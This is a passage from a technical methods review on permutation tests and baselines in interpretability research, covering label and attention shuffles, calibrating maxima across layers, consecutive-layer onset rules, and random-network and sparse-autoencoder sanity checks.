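Agreement in direction is better evidence of a shared function than overlap between lists of top heads, because a head that writes long vectors under every contrast need not write them in the same direction. For sycophancy and false statements, the average cosine between what a top head writes in the two tasks was 0.43 to 0.81 in six models. The heads for agreement with opinions also overlap with the other lists in five models, but the opinion direction is almost perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14).

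### Shuffling example labels

Shuffling the example labels gives each component its own null distribution, on its own scale. This is useful for write norms, which can't be negative and so don't average out to zero when there is no effect.

Suppose a late head's output differs between the two prompts of a pair by a vector of length 10, but in a random direction for each pair. Averaging the differences over 200 pairs still gives a write norm of about 10/√200, or 0.71. Suppose an early head has random differences of length 1 plus a consistent difference of length 0.5. Its write norm is about 0.5, so the late head ranks higher although it contributes only noise. Swapping the two labels in a random half of the pairs leaves the late head's norm at about 0.71 but reduces the early head's to about 0.07. The early head's observed score is therefore about seven times its null score, while the late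 head's is about equal to its null score.

Swapping within pairs also satisfies the exchangeability assumption. The two prompts in a pair share a question, and a free shuffle would mix differences between questions into the null distribution.

The null can be far from the value that simple theory suggests. Pandey reports a permutation null for the cosine between the sycophancy and false-statement directions in the residual stream, and its 95th percentile is between 0.30 and 0.50 in six models. The 95th percentile for independent random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's stream, would be about 0.03. The observed cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 exceed the permutation null in every model, but in two of them by less than 0.1. *Gathered, Not Admitted* trained a probe to identify which of 20 languages a passage was in. Chance accuracy is nominally 0.05, but probes with shuffled labels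 reached 0.090 because they were also scored at their best layer. The real probe's accuracy was 0.575 to 0.808, depending on the task in the prompt.

A label shuffle can show that two groups differ without showing what distinguishes them. Pandey also compared prompts on which a model gave in to the user with prompts on which it disagreed, by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference exceeded the 95th percentile of 1,000 label shuffles in 15 of 27 layers, far more than the one or two expected by chance. Growth in norms across layers can't explain this result, because each layer's null grows with them. But the model may give in mostly on questions that are hard for it, and shuffling the labels breaks their link with difficulty as well as with sycophancy.

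A researcher who can measure such a confound can hold it fixed by shuffling labels only within bins of similar values. He, Shen and colleagues (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026) asked when in training the rows of the unembedding matrix, one for each token, come to encode word categories such as animals. They trained a probe for each of 35 categories. Tokens in one category may also be similar in frequency or row norm, which a probe could use instead of meaning. One of their controls therefore shuffles the category labels only among tokens that are similar in frequency, length, row norm, spacing and token type.

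Suppose 40 of 100 rare tokens are animals, but 10 of 100 common ones are. A probe that labels every rare token an animal, and no common ones, is right for 80% of the animals and 60% of the rest, an average of 70%. Shuffling the labels freely gives an expected score of 50%, so the probe seems to recognize animals. Shuffling them within the two frequency bins leaves 40 animals among the rare tokens and 10 among the common ones, so the expected score is also 70%.

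The same scheme works for neurons, with bins for layer and firing rate. Coarse bins only partly remove the confound, while very fine bins may contain a single item, which leaves nothing to shuffle.

### Shuffling attention weights within a row

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* uses a row shuffle to choose layers for steering. Its prompts begin with a prefix that evokes a concept, such as an instruction to refuse the question. For each head, the test sums the attention from a token near the end of the prompt to the prefix, then shuffles that token's attention weights 500 times. A layer's score is the share of heads and prompts with p at most 0.01. Across 25 concepts and two Llama models, steering the highest-scoring layers generally succeeded more often than steering the lowest-scoring ones.

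The shuffle leaves out the first token and the token's attention to itself. Without the first exclusion, attention to the sink would dominate the null distribution. For example, if a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and the target consists of 10 later tokens out of 50, a full shuffle moves the 0.7 into the target 20% of the time. The p-value then can't fall much below 0.2, however strongly the head prefers the target among the remaining tokens. The observed sum has to omit the same tokens as the shuffled one. As printed, the paper's formula for the observed score sums the whole row, which would give 1 for every head, so it presumably contains a misprint.

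Excluding the sink doesn't correct for a preference for recent tokens. For example, the attention of a head at position 21 might halve with each step back, regardless of content. There are 19 tokens to shuffle, at positions 2 to 20. If the target is the last five, they receive 97% of the attention on these 19 tokens, more than any other of the 11,628 possible sets of five, so the test gives p of about 0.0001. If the target is the first five, the same head gets p = 1. In the steering study the prefix comes first, so heads that favor recent tokens are less likely to pass and heads that favor early positions are more likely to.

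A better null compares attention at equal distances. For example, a researcher could replace the target with unrelated text in many prompts, record how much attention the head gives to each distance, and use those values as the null. This would also preserve the similarity between neighbouring tokens' weights. A free shuffle breaks up that similarity, which usually makes the null for a continuous span too narrow.

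### Shuffling the wrong unit

A claim about a layer needs a sample of layers, which shuffling heads can't provide. *Gathered, Not Admitted* measured how much more attention heads gave to a passage when the task depended on its language. It compared layer 39 of a Qwen model with three other layers, each with 24 heads. The largest shift in layer 39 was 4.5 times the median shift in the other layers, but when the labels of all 96 heads were shuffled, a random layer scored 3.46 on the same statistic.

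Most of that ratio comes from comparing a maximum with a median. If the shifts followed an exponential distribution with no difference between layers, the largest of 24 would average 3.8 times the mean and the median would be 0.69 times the mean, a ratio of about 5.4. In the real data, the ratio between the two medians is only 1.90, and the ratio between the two maxima is only 1.16.

Shuffling all the heads would be misleading even with a fairer statistic, because heads in one layer share an input and tend to have similar scores. Suppose scores vary within a layer with a standard deviation of 1, and the layers' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The measured average of 24 heads then varies between layers with a standard deviation of about 0.54. Shuffling separates heads that have similar scores, which reduces this to 0.23 or less. A layer only one standard deviation above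 average would then appear to be more than two standard deviations above. Shuffling whole layers would avoid this, but with only four layers, the p-value couldn't go below 0.25.

The paper's activation-patching experiments had a similar problem. One random pairing of texts gave 21 significant components out of 42, and three others gave 19, 15 and 23. Only 14 components were significant under all four pairings, and ten of the twelve that the paper lists as unstable were single heads. A p-value from one pairing does not measure variation between pairings.

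Layers are the right unit for a claim that two scores rise and fall together with depth, but neighbouring layers are too similar to be exchangeable. He et al. address the same problem in training checkpoints. To test whether six measures of change in the unembedding matrix peak at the same time, they circularly shift each series by a random amount, which preserves its shape and breaks only its alignment with the others. A 32-layer profile would allow only 32 shifts, so p couldn't go below 0.031, and shifting would put the last layer next to the first.

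### Searching over metrics and cut-offs

A researcher who tries several metrics and reports the best has to give the null the same freedom. Bektursun named four heads that matter for non-language tasks and also rank 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st of 192 for copying in English text. The probability that four random heads all fall in the top 38 is C(38, 4)/C(192, 4), or 0.0013. But two other attention metrics were available, as were other cut-offs. Bektursun shuffled the scores 10,000 times and kept the best result from each shuffle over increasingly wide searches:

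| Search | p |
|---|---|
| Copying score, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Three metrics, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Copying score, top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 |
| Three metrics, top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0133 |

The full search raises p tenfold. The second row is probably wrong, since three independent chances of 0.0013 each should give about 0.004. The last row is close to the expected value. A head in the top 30 or 38 is also in the top 50, so only the widest cut-off matters, and it gives 0.0042 for one metric and about 0.0126 for three.

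Even 0.0133 is too low, because the test leaves out one of the five heads whose removal did the most damage. Bektursun named only the four that ranked in the top 38 for copying, and the fifth ranked 114th. Testing only those four makes success certain even under the null. Counting all five gives the probability of 0.006 mentioned earlier, and allowing the same search over metrics and cut-offs raises it to about 0.05. These shuffles also move scores between the six layers, so they don't correct for depth.

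Shuffling the head labels once and applying the result to every metric is usually better, because it preserves the correlations between metrics. Searching over three nearly identical metrics adds little freedom, so the correction should be small. The same approach works for a search over layers, which the next section covers.

### Too few shuffles

As with control draws, 20 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.048. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, testing 144 heads at an overall level of 0.05 requires at least 2,879 shuffles per head, and testing 5,120 heads requires at least 102,399.

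The steering study divides the number of shuffles that match the observed score by 500, without adding one to the numerator and denominator, but the resulting error is small at the study's threshold. A head passes if at most five shuffles match its observed score, which happens by chance with probability 6/501, or 0.012 instead of 0.01.

A p-value near the threshold also varies from run to run. If the exact p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 1,000 shuffles has a standard error of 0.007, so two researchers with the same data could reach opposite conclusions.

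Sometimes more shuffles don't help because there are too few distinct arrangements. Suppose two lists each contain one head from layer 8 and one from layer 9, with 12 heads per layer, and the lists agree on both. A within-layer shuffle has only 144 possible outcomes, so p is 1/144, or about 0.007, no matter how many shuffles the researcher runs.

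## Searching across layers and setting a threshold for each

Researchers often compute a statistic at every layer, then report where it is highest or where it first becomes significant. Both claims need more care than a test at one layer chosen in advance, because the highest of many scores is partly luck and the score expected by chance can differ from layer to layer. Neighbouring layers are also so similar that three significant layers in a row may be little better evidence than one.

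### Inflation from choosing the best layer

The best-studied case is the comparison of whole models. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. As evidence, they compared every layer of a vision model with every layer of a language model and kept the highest similarity. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score tends to be higher even if the representations are unrelated.

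Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated how large this effect can be. Suppose the scores of M unrelated layer pairs have mean μ, and the chance that any one of them exceeds μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), roughly as for a normal distribution. The chance that at least one of the M scores does so is then at most M times as large, which leads to

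E[maximum] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant (3 is large enough). The argument only adds up probabilities, so the layer pairs don't have to be independent.

Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, sixteen times as many. The last term, which is an upper limit on the inflation, is larger for the deeper models by a factor of only √(ln 2,304 / ln 144), or about 1.25. The actual inflation depends on how similar the layers are. If all the layers of each model were identical, there would be none. For independent normal scores, the expected maximum is about 2.6σ above the mean with 144 pairs and 3.5σ with 2,304.

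Width has a separate effect, because it raises every score and not just the highest one. A common similarity measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment),

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the two models' centred activations for the same n inputs, one row per input, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is a sum of squares, so chance correlations add up instead of cancelling. For unrelated representations with d dimensions, this gives a baseline of order d/n. With independent normal data it comes to about d/(n + d), so for 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations score about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096. Deeper models are usually wider too, which means that a raw maximum often contains both effects.

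Neighbour-based measures largely avoid the width effect. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its baseline is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

### Calibrating the maximum

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by running the whole search on shuffled data:

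1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair and record the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the pairing of inputs, so that the first model's response to one image is matched with the second model's response to another image's caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the second model.
3. Recompute the whole table and take its maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. They recommend at least 200.
5. Sort the K shuffled maxima together with T, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the critical value τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st smallest of 201 values.
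6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

The division in step 6 keeps a perfect similarity at 1. With an observed maximum of 0.6 and a critical value of 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. The same shuffles also give a permutation p-value for the maximum.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between layers, and so the effective size of the search. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't correct for the search, because about 5% of unrelated pairs exceed their own critical values by chance. With 2,304 pairs, that is about 115 pairs, and the maximum is the highest score among them. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, both the raw maximum and the maximum of separately calibrated scores rose with depth, while the score from the steps above did not. But the simulated layers were independent of one another,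 so the raw inflation was probably larger than in real models of the same depth.

Shuffling inputs adds little computation because it doesn't require running the models again. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on one graphics card, or about 3 seconds for 144 pairs and 46 seconds for 2,304.

### Which convergence claims survived

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability:

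| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both linear CKA and neighbour overlap, so the dispute is only about whether similarity grows with capability. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. A weaker trend remains for linear CKA, but the 204 pairs include only 12 language models, so a correlation of 0.45 is hard to interpret.

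*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the calibration can remove a real trend. The critical value for a maximum tends to follow the largest chance baseline among the layer pairs, even if the best observed score comes from a different pair. Suppose two small models have a best score of 0.50 and a largest baseline of 0.20. Their calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.38. Two larger models have a best score of 0.60 at a layer pair whose baseline is also 0.20, but another pair has a baseline of 0.45. Their calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 0.27. The larger models rank lower, although their best pair exceeds its own baseline by more.

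Neighbour overlap has the same baseline for every layer pair, so this reversal can't happen with that measure unless the scores are very close. Some of the contrast in the table could therefore come from the procedure. The objection seems weaker for unbiased CKA, which lost its trend most completely, because its expected value under random pairing is zero at any width. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration for all its similarity measures, so the objection may apply to some of its results too.

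A fairer version would standardize each layer pair's statistic, using that pair's mean and standard deviation under shuffling, before taking the maximum. Every shuffle would need the same steps. This would make the layer pairs comparable, and the null would still account for the search across them.

### The best layer, head or neuron in one model

The same method works for a search within one model. *Readable, Faithful, Used* patched activations at each of 32 layers to find where a language model uses demographic information. Its statistic was a paired t, the average difference between the resulting shift in output and a control, divided by the standard error of that difference. If patching had no specific effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The permutation test therefore flips the signs of randomly chosen differences, uses the same flips at all 32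 layers, and records the largest t. According to the paper, reporting average effects without correcting for selection and for clustering in the data would have led to three wrong localizations.

For heads, a researcher can shuffle the example labels many times, recomputing every head's score after each shuffle and recording the highest. A head whose real score exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant after correction for the whole search. The scores first need a common scale, such as the standardized one above. Otherwise most of the maxima will come from late layers, which write longer vectors, and the threshold will be so high that early heads can hardly reach it.

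If the scores have roughly normal tails, the maximum expected by chance grows slowly with model size. The term √(log M) is only 1.31 times as large for the 5,120 heads of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. If the tails are exponential, the maximum grows with log M, and the factor is 1.72. Neuron scores often have a few extreme values, so a formula that assumes normal tails is risky, whereas the permutation test uses the data's actual tails.

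Scoring the chosen component on new data also removes the inflation from the search, as in Huang's ablation study. It doesn't remove a width baseline, which is present in the new data too. Neither method proves that the winning layer is better than the runner-up. If layers 20 and 21 both exceed the critical value and differ by less than their sampling error, the data support an effect around those layers but don't identify the best one.

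Inflation matters less when researchers use the score only to choose a layer and then test that choice in a separate experiment, as in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. The highest layer score there is probably inflated, but the steering can succeed even if that score is inaccurate.

### A null that changes from layer to layer

The objection about baselines is part of a wider problem, because the whole null distribution can change with depth. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, show how misleading a fixed reference can be. They recorded the residual streams of four language models playing 144 simple two-action games. In each game, one action was "canonical", meaning that the game's structure favoured it most.

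At every layer, they computed a decision direction and an incentive direction. The decision direction is the difference between the average streams for canonical and non-canonical choices. The incentive direction is the covariance between the stream and the payoff advantage of the canonical action. A small angle between them would suggest that the model represents the incentive and its choice similarly.

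Two directions computed from correlated labels tend to align even when the activations have nothing to do with either label. Incentives and choices are correlated across games, so 90 degrees is the wrong reference for the angle between their directions, even though unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Ferraz and colleagues therefore shuffled the games while keeping each game's incentive and choices together. The median angle under this null was about 55 degrees, which is what a correlation of about 0.57 between the two sets of labels would produce in a space with many equally important dimensions.

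The spread of the null depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. A standard measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. With 100 directions of equal variance, PR is 100. If one of them has 100 times the variance of each of the others, PR falls to about 3.9. The cosine between two random directions drawn from such activations has a standard deviation of about 1/√PR, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. In the second case, an angle of 60 degrees is therefore only one standard deviation from perpendicular.

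The measurements fit this account. Across the layers of each model, the rank correlation between the width of the null and the participation ratio was between −0.78 and −0.98, so the null tended to be wider where the activations occupied fewer effective dimensions. The null widened with depth in the three dense models but narrowed in GPT-OSS, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. However, the GPT-OSS recordings came from different positions in different responses. A correction that assumed the same trend with depth in every model could therefore make the results worse for some models.

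A fixed reference can also mislead in GPT-OSS. In a later recording that used the same position in every response, the angle at the final layer was 39 degrees. This had p = 0.28 under the layer's own null, though it would look like strong alignment against a reference of 90 degrees. Low effective dimension may also help explain why Pandey's permutation null for cosines was much wider than simple theory predicts. A 95th percentile of 0.30 to 0.50 would correspond to roughly 10 to 30 effective dimensions instead of thousands.

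Some statistics don't need a different threshold at each layer. In the study of persistence rules described next, the thresholds for a probe's score varied by only about 0.003 over 48 layers, so a single threshold would have worked nearly as well. Establishing this required computing the null at every layer.

### Runs of significant layers

To report where an effect begins, researchers often require several significant layers in a row, assuming that a chance result would not last. But the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next, so a chance pattern that makes one layer significant is likely to make the next one significant too. If a layer adds an output perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, the stream before and after it still has a cosine similarity of 0.96. With a 5% false-positive rate at each layer, three particular layers would all be significant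 by chance about once in 8,000 cases if layers were independent, and the dependence between them probably makes this more common.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured how often such rules give a false onset. Their model was Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. It isn't a language model, but each of its 48 blocks also updates a running representation. They trained a probe on the output of each block to identify the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket, then built the null as follows:

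1. Shuffle the pocket labels within each protein, which preserves the number of positive labels in every protein.
2. Retrain the probe at all 48 layers with the same shuffled labels. The resulting 48 scores form one null trajectory.
3. Repeat this 100 times, and set each layer's threshold at the 96th smallest of its 100 null scores.
4. Take each null trajectory in turn, recompute the thresholds from the other 99, and check whether the rule finds an onset.

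Leaving out the trajectory under test matters because it would otherwise help to raise the threshold it has to exceed. The share of null trajectories with an onset is the rule's false-onset rate. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured it in four groups of proteins. The last column of this table gives the rate that 48 independent layers would produce:

| Consecutive layers required | Measured false-onset rate | Rate if layers were independent |
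|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 10% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 2–4% | below 0.001% |

Dependence between layers lowers the false-positive rate when a single significant layer is enough, because 48 similar layers give fewer separate chances of an error. But it makes longer false runs more common, and the three-layer rule gave a false onset about 25 to 30 times as often as independence would predict. Requiring five layers brought the rate close to 5%. With only 100 trajectories per group, the differences between 4% and 7% could easily be noise.

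The estimated onset can be many layers off when the signal is weak. In a simulation with 65 layers, a weak signal began at layer 20, and the noise had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers. The three-layer rule put the onset at layer 1, or at layer 22 when the noise was independent. The five-layer rule gave exactly 20 under correlated noise, but this was partly luck, because the estimate ranged from layer 0 to layer 22 when the researchers resampled the proteins. With a strong signal, every version of the rule found the right layer.

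A run of five layers is not a safe requirement for all models, because deeper networks have more places for a false run to occur and more similar layers make each run longer. A researcher can calibrate the requirement by recording the longest run above threshold in each null trajectory and requiring a run longer than 95% of these. This applies the maximum-statistic idea to run length instead of score height. Each null trajectory has to use the same shuffle at every layer, since separate shuffles would remove the dependence between neighbouring layers and make long runs look far too rare.

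Ferraz and colleagues used the less reliable kind of rule to find where alignment begins in the dense models. They took the first of three consecutive layers with p below 0.05, and drew new shuffles at each layer. This put the onset at layer 56 in two Qwen models and layer 37 in a Llama model, all with 80 layers. New shuffles work for testing one layer at a time, but they can't be used to estimate how often three consecutive layers would pass by chance. The agreement between the Qwen models isn't independent confirmation, because one is a further-trained version of the other. Ferraz and colleagues call the onsets exploratory, and their broader claim that alignment appears late is safer than the exact layers.

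Even a well-calibrated run mainly shows that an effect exists somewhere in it. Brain researchers have the same difficulty with tests that group neighbouring time points into clusters. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, points out that such a test gives one p-value for the whole cluster and doesn't control errors at individual time points, so the start of a cluster is not a reliable estimate of when the effect began. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues note that Rousselet recommends change-point detection, which estimates where a curve's behaviour changes, but they kept their own rule because they had committed to it in advance.

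Their real data were not a hard test of the rule, because pocket information was above the threshold at all 48 layers in all four groups, so every onset was the first layer. They therefore relied on a second measure, also chosen in advance: accumulation depth, the first layer at which the score has reached 90% of its total gain over its first-layer value. With the main set of features, accumulation depth ranged from layer 14 to layer 22 across the groups.

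Using accumulation depth also avoids mistaking a weak signal for a late one. Suppose two signals both begin at layer 10 and level off at layer 30, but one rises by 0.02 per layer and the other by 0.01. With a threshold 0.055 above the starting score, the onset is layer 13 for the stronger signal and layer 16 for the weaker one, but both reach 90% of their gain at layer 28. However, the total gain depends on the highest score among all the layers, and selecting the highest score inflates it. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for the accumulation depths.

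## Untrained networks and rotated bases as baselines

A researcher can also run the same analysis on an untrained network and see how much of the result remains. If a probe predicts grammar from an untrained network's activations almost as accurately as from a trained network's, training can't explain most of its accuracy. A milder baseline keeps the trained network but rotates a layer's activations, which preserves the layer's information and changes only which neurons carry it.

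### Saliency maps, probes and a dead salmon

The untrained baseline became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that such maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are replaced with random ones. The outline of a bird in a saliency map may therefore come from the photograph rather than from anything the classifier learned. Studies published in 2018 and 2019 found a similar problem with probes, which recovered linguistic information from randomized embeddings with surprisingly high accuracy.

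Méloux and colleagues call these cases "dead salmon" artifacts, after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for testing so many spots. As a counterpart in interpretability, Méloux and colleagues took a BERT model with random weights and averaged its token vectors over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences.

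The analogy is loose because the salmon's signal was noise, while the probe's accuracy on new sentences is probably real. Even a random embedding gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence is a random linear mix of its word frequencies, and a probe can learn which direction goes with "awful". The random network therefore contains information about sentiment, but that information comes from the words and not from training.

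### Testing against random weights

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a hypothesis test. They compute a statistic, such as probe accuracy, on the trained network, recompute it on B networks with fresh random weights, and apply the permutation-test formula to the results. They used 20 random networks for each of three tasks.

The sentiment probes were trained on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. With 20 random networks, p falls below 0.05 only if the trained network beats all of them, so at every layer at least one random BERT did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.

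For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than those measured against a baseline that always guesses the most common label. For example, suppose a probe is right on 80% of 1,000 sentences. Guessing gives 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the probe is about 19 standard deviations above chance. If random networks average 72% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the probe is only 2.7 standard deviations above their average.

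The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The baseline networks kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the later weights, so the test measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings. The final layers beat this baseline by about 25 standard deviations. The accuracy figures are unreliable, because Méloux and colleagues write that random layers make the coordinates harder to read but report an R² of 0.12 for the embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers. One of the numbers is presumably a misprint.

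Twenty random networks are too few to test every layer separately, because no single layer could remain significant after correcting for BERT's 12 layers. Recording the best layer of each random network, as in the previous section, would correct for searching across layers without requiring hundreds of networks.

A significant result shows only that training changed the score, not that it did so for the claimed reason. Méloux and colleagues describe removing these artifacts as "a very low bar".

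### Sparse autoencoders trained on random models

Two kinds of experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are easy to confuse. Training an ordinary SAE on a random language model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned, while training a partly random SAE on an ordinary model tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the first kind of experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

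| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Re-randomized | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

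Their main score came from automated interpretability, in which a language model writes a description of a feature from the passages that activate it most, then judges whether highlighted tokens in passages fit that description. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the randomized versions about as well as those of the trained model.

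Trained weights scored near chance in the control, which gave them inconsistent token vectors, while random weights with consistent token vectors scored well. This suggests that the score depends more on consistent token vectors than on trained weights, although the control also gave the trained weights input unlike any used in training.

Heap and colleagues give two reasons why a random network might produce interpretable features. The first is that it preserves structure already in the text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero feature strengths and D holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

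Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the feature strengths are the same, so an SAE can still find the features. On this view, the SAE correctly describes a real property of the text.

The second reason is that random networks may create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on the output. The SAEs could compress the outputs almost equally well whether the input was built from sparse features or was unstructured Gaussian noise, although the two kinds of input differed a lot. Both effects could occur in a transformer, and the experiments don't show which is larger.

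### Scores that separate trained from random models

The features of trained and random models do differ. In a step-0 model, one feature fired on the word "papers" in passages about abrasives, proofreading and vehicle documents. A feature in layer 8 of the trained model fired on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about local economies. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a feature most, found the share of its total activation that falls on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of these shares, as one would for attention weights. Entropy is low when a feature fires on only a few distinct tokens. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained model but stayed lower in the random ones. The control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. Only the trained model had features with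 both high entropy and good descriptions.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, made a similar comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B, using the finished model and its step-0 version. Their results were mixed:

- Sparse probing, which tries to recognize a concept from a few features, clearly favoured the finished model. SAEs on the random model did about as well as single entries of the residual stream, or worse.
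- Spurious correlation removal also favoured the finished model. This test trains a classifier on data where, for example, every professor is male and every nurse female, then measures how far removing the gender features corrects it.
- Automated interpretability favoured the finished model only slightly.
- Targeted probe perturbation favoured the random model. This test removes the features for one class, such as dentists, and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others.

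Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their interpretability results may differ from Heap and colleagues' because the scoring methods differ. But Heap and colleagues also tried SAEBench's kind of scoring, and the trained and random models again looked similar.

Part of the sparse-probing gap between the trained and random models is already present in the residual stream, where a probe reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. If chance accuracy is 50%, the random model retains 34 of the trained model's 44 points above chance, or 77%. A useful comparison would therefore report how much of each model's own probe accuracy its SAE features recover.

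Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the perturbation result, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But a lower start also leaves less room for accuracy to fall, so it doesn't fully explain the result. Another possible explanation is that single-word features are easy to separate. Removing a feature for the word "dentist" should damage the dentist probe and hardly affect the probe for architects.

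Independent evidence also counts against this metric. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked SAEs while they were being trained on an already trained Gemma model. With 500 features removed, the scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both fell as training went on. With ten removed, spurious correlation removal still fell in two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric, which also weakens the evidence from spurious correlation removal in Pythia.

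Sparse probing is more reliable, especially in a newer version, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin estimates that, with one feature per concept, the scores of two single runs must differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable under the older version, but by only 0.004 under sae-probes.

Automated interpretability scores seem to be insensitive in general. Heap and colleagues also trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions instead of 64 times as many. These SAEs reconstructed activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores. The failure to separate trained from random models is therefore partly a weakness of the score. Other researchers have separated trained from random models using one-layer transformers and models that play chess.

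### Partly random autoencoders on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions.
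- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so only the firing thresholds and the decoder can learn.

These are the averages over three training runs for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
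|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

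Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on both metrics, and choosing the best baseline for each metric inflates the comparison, just as choosing the best layer does.

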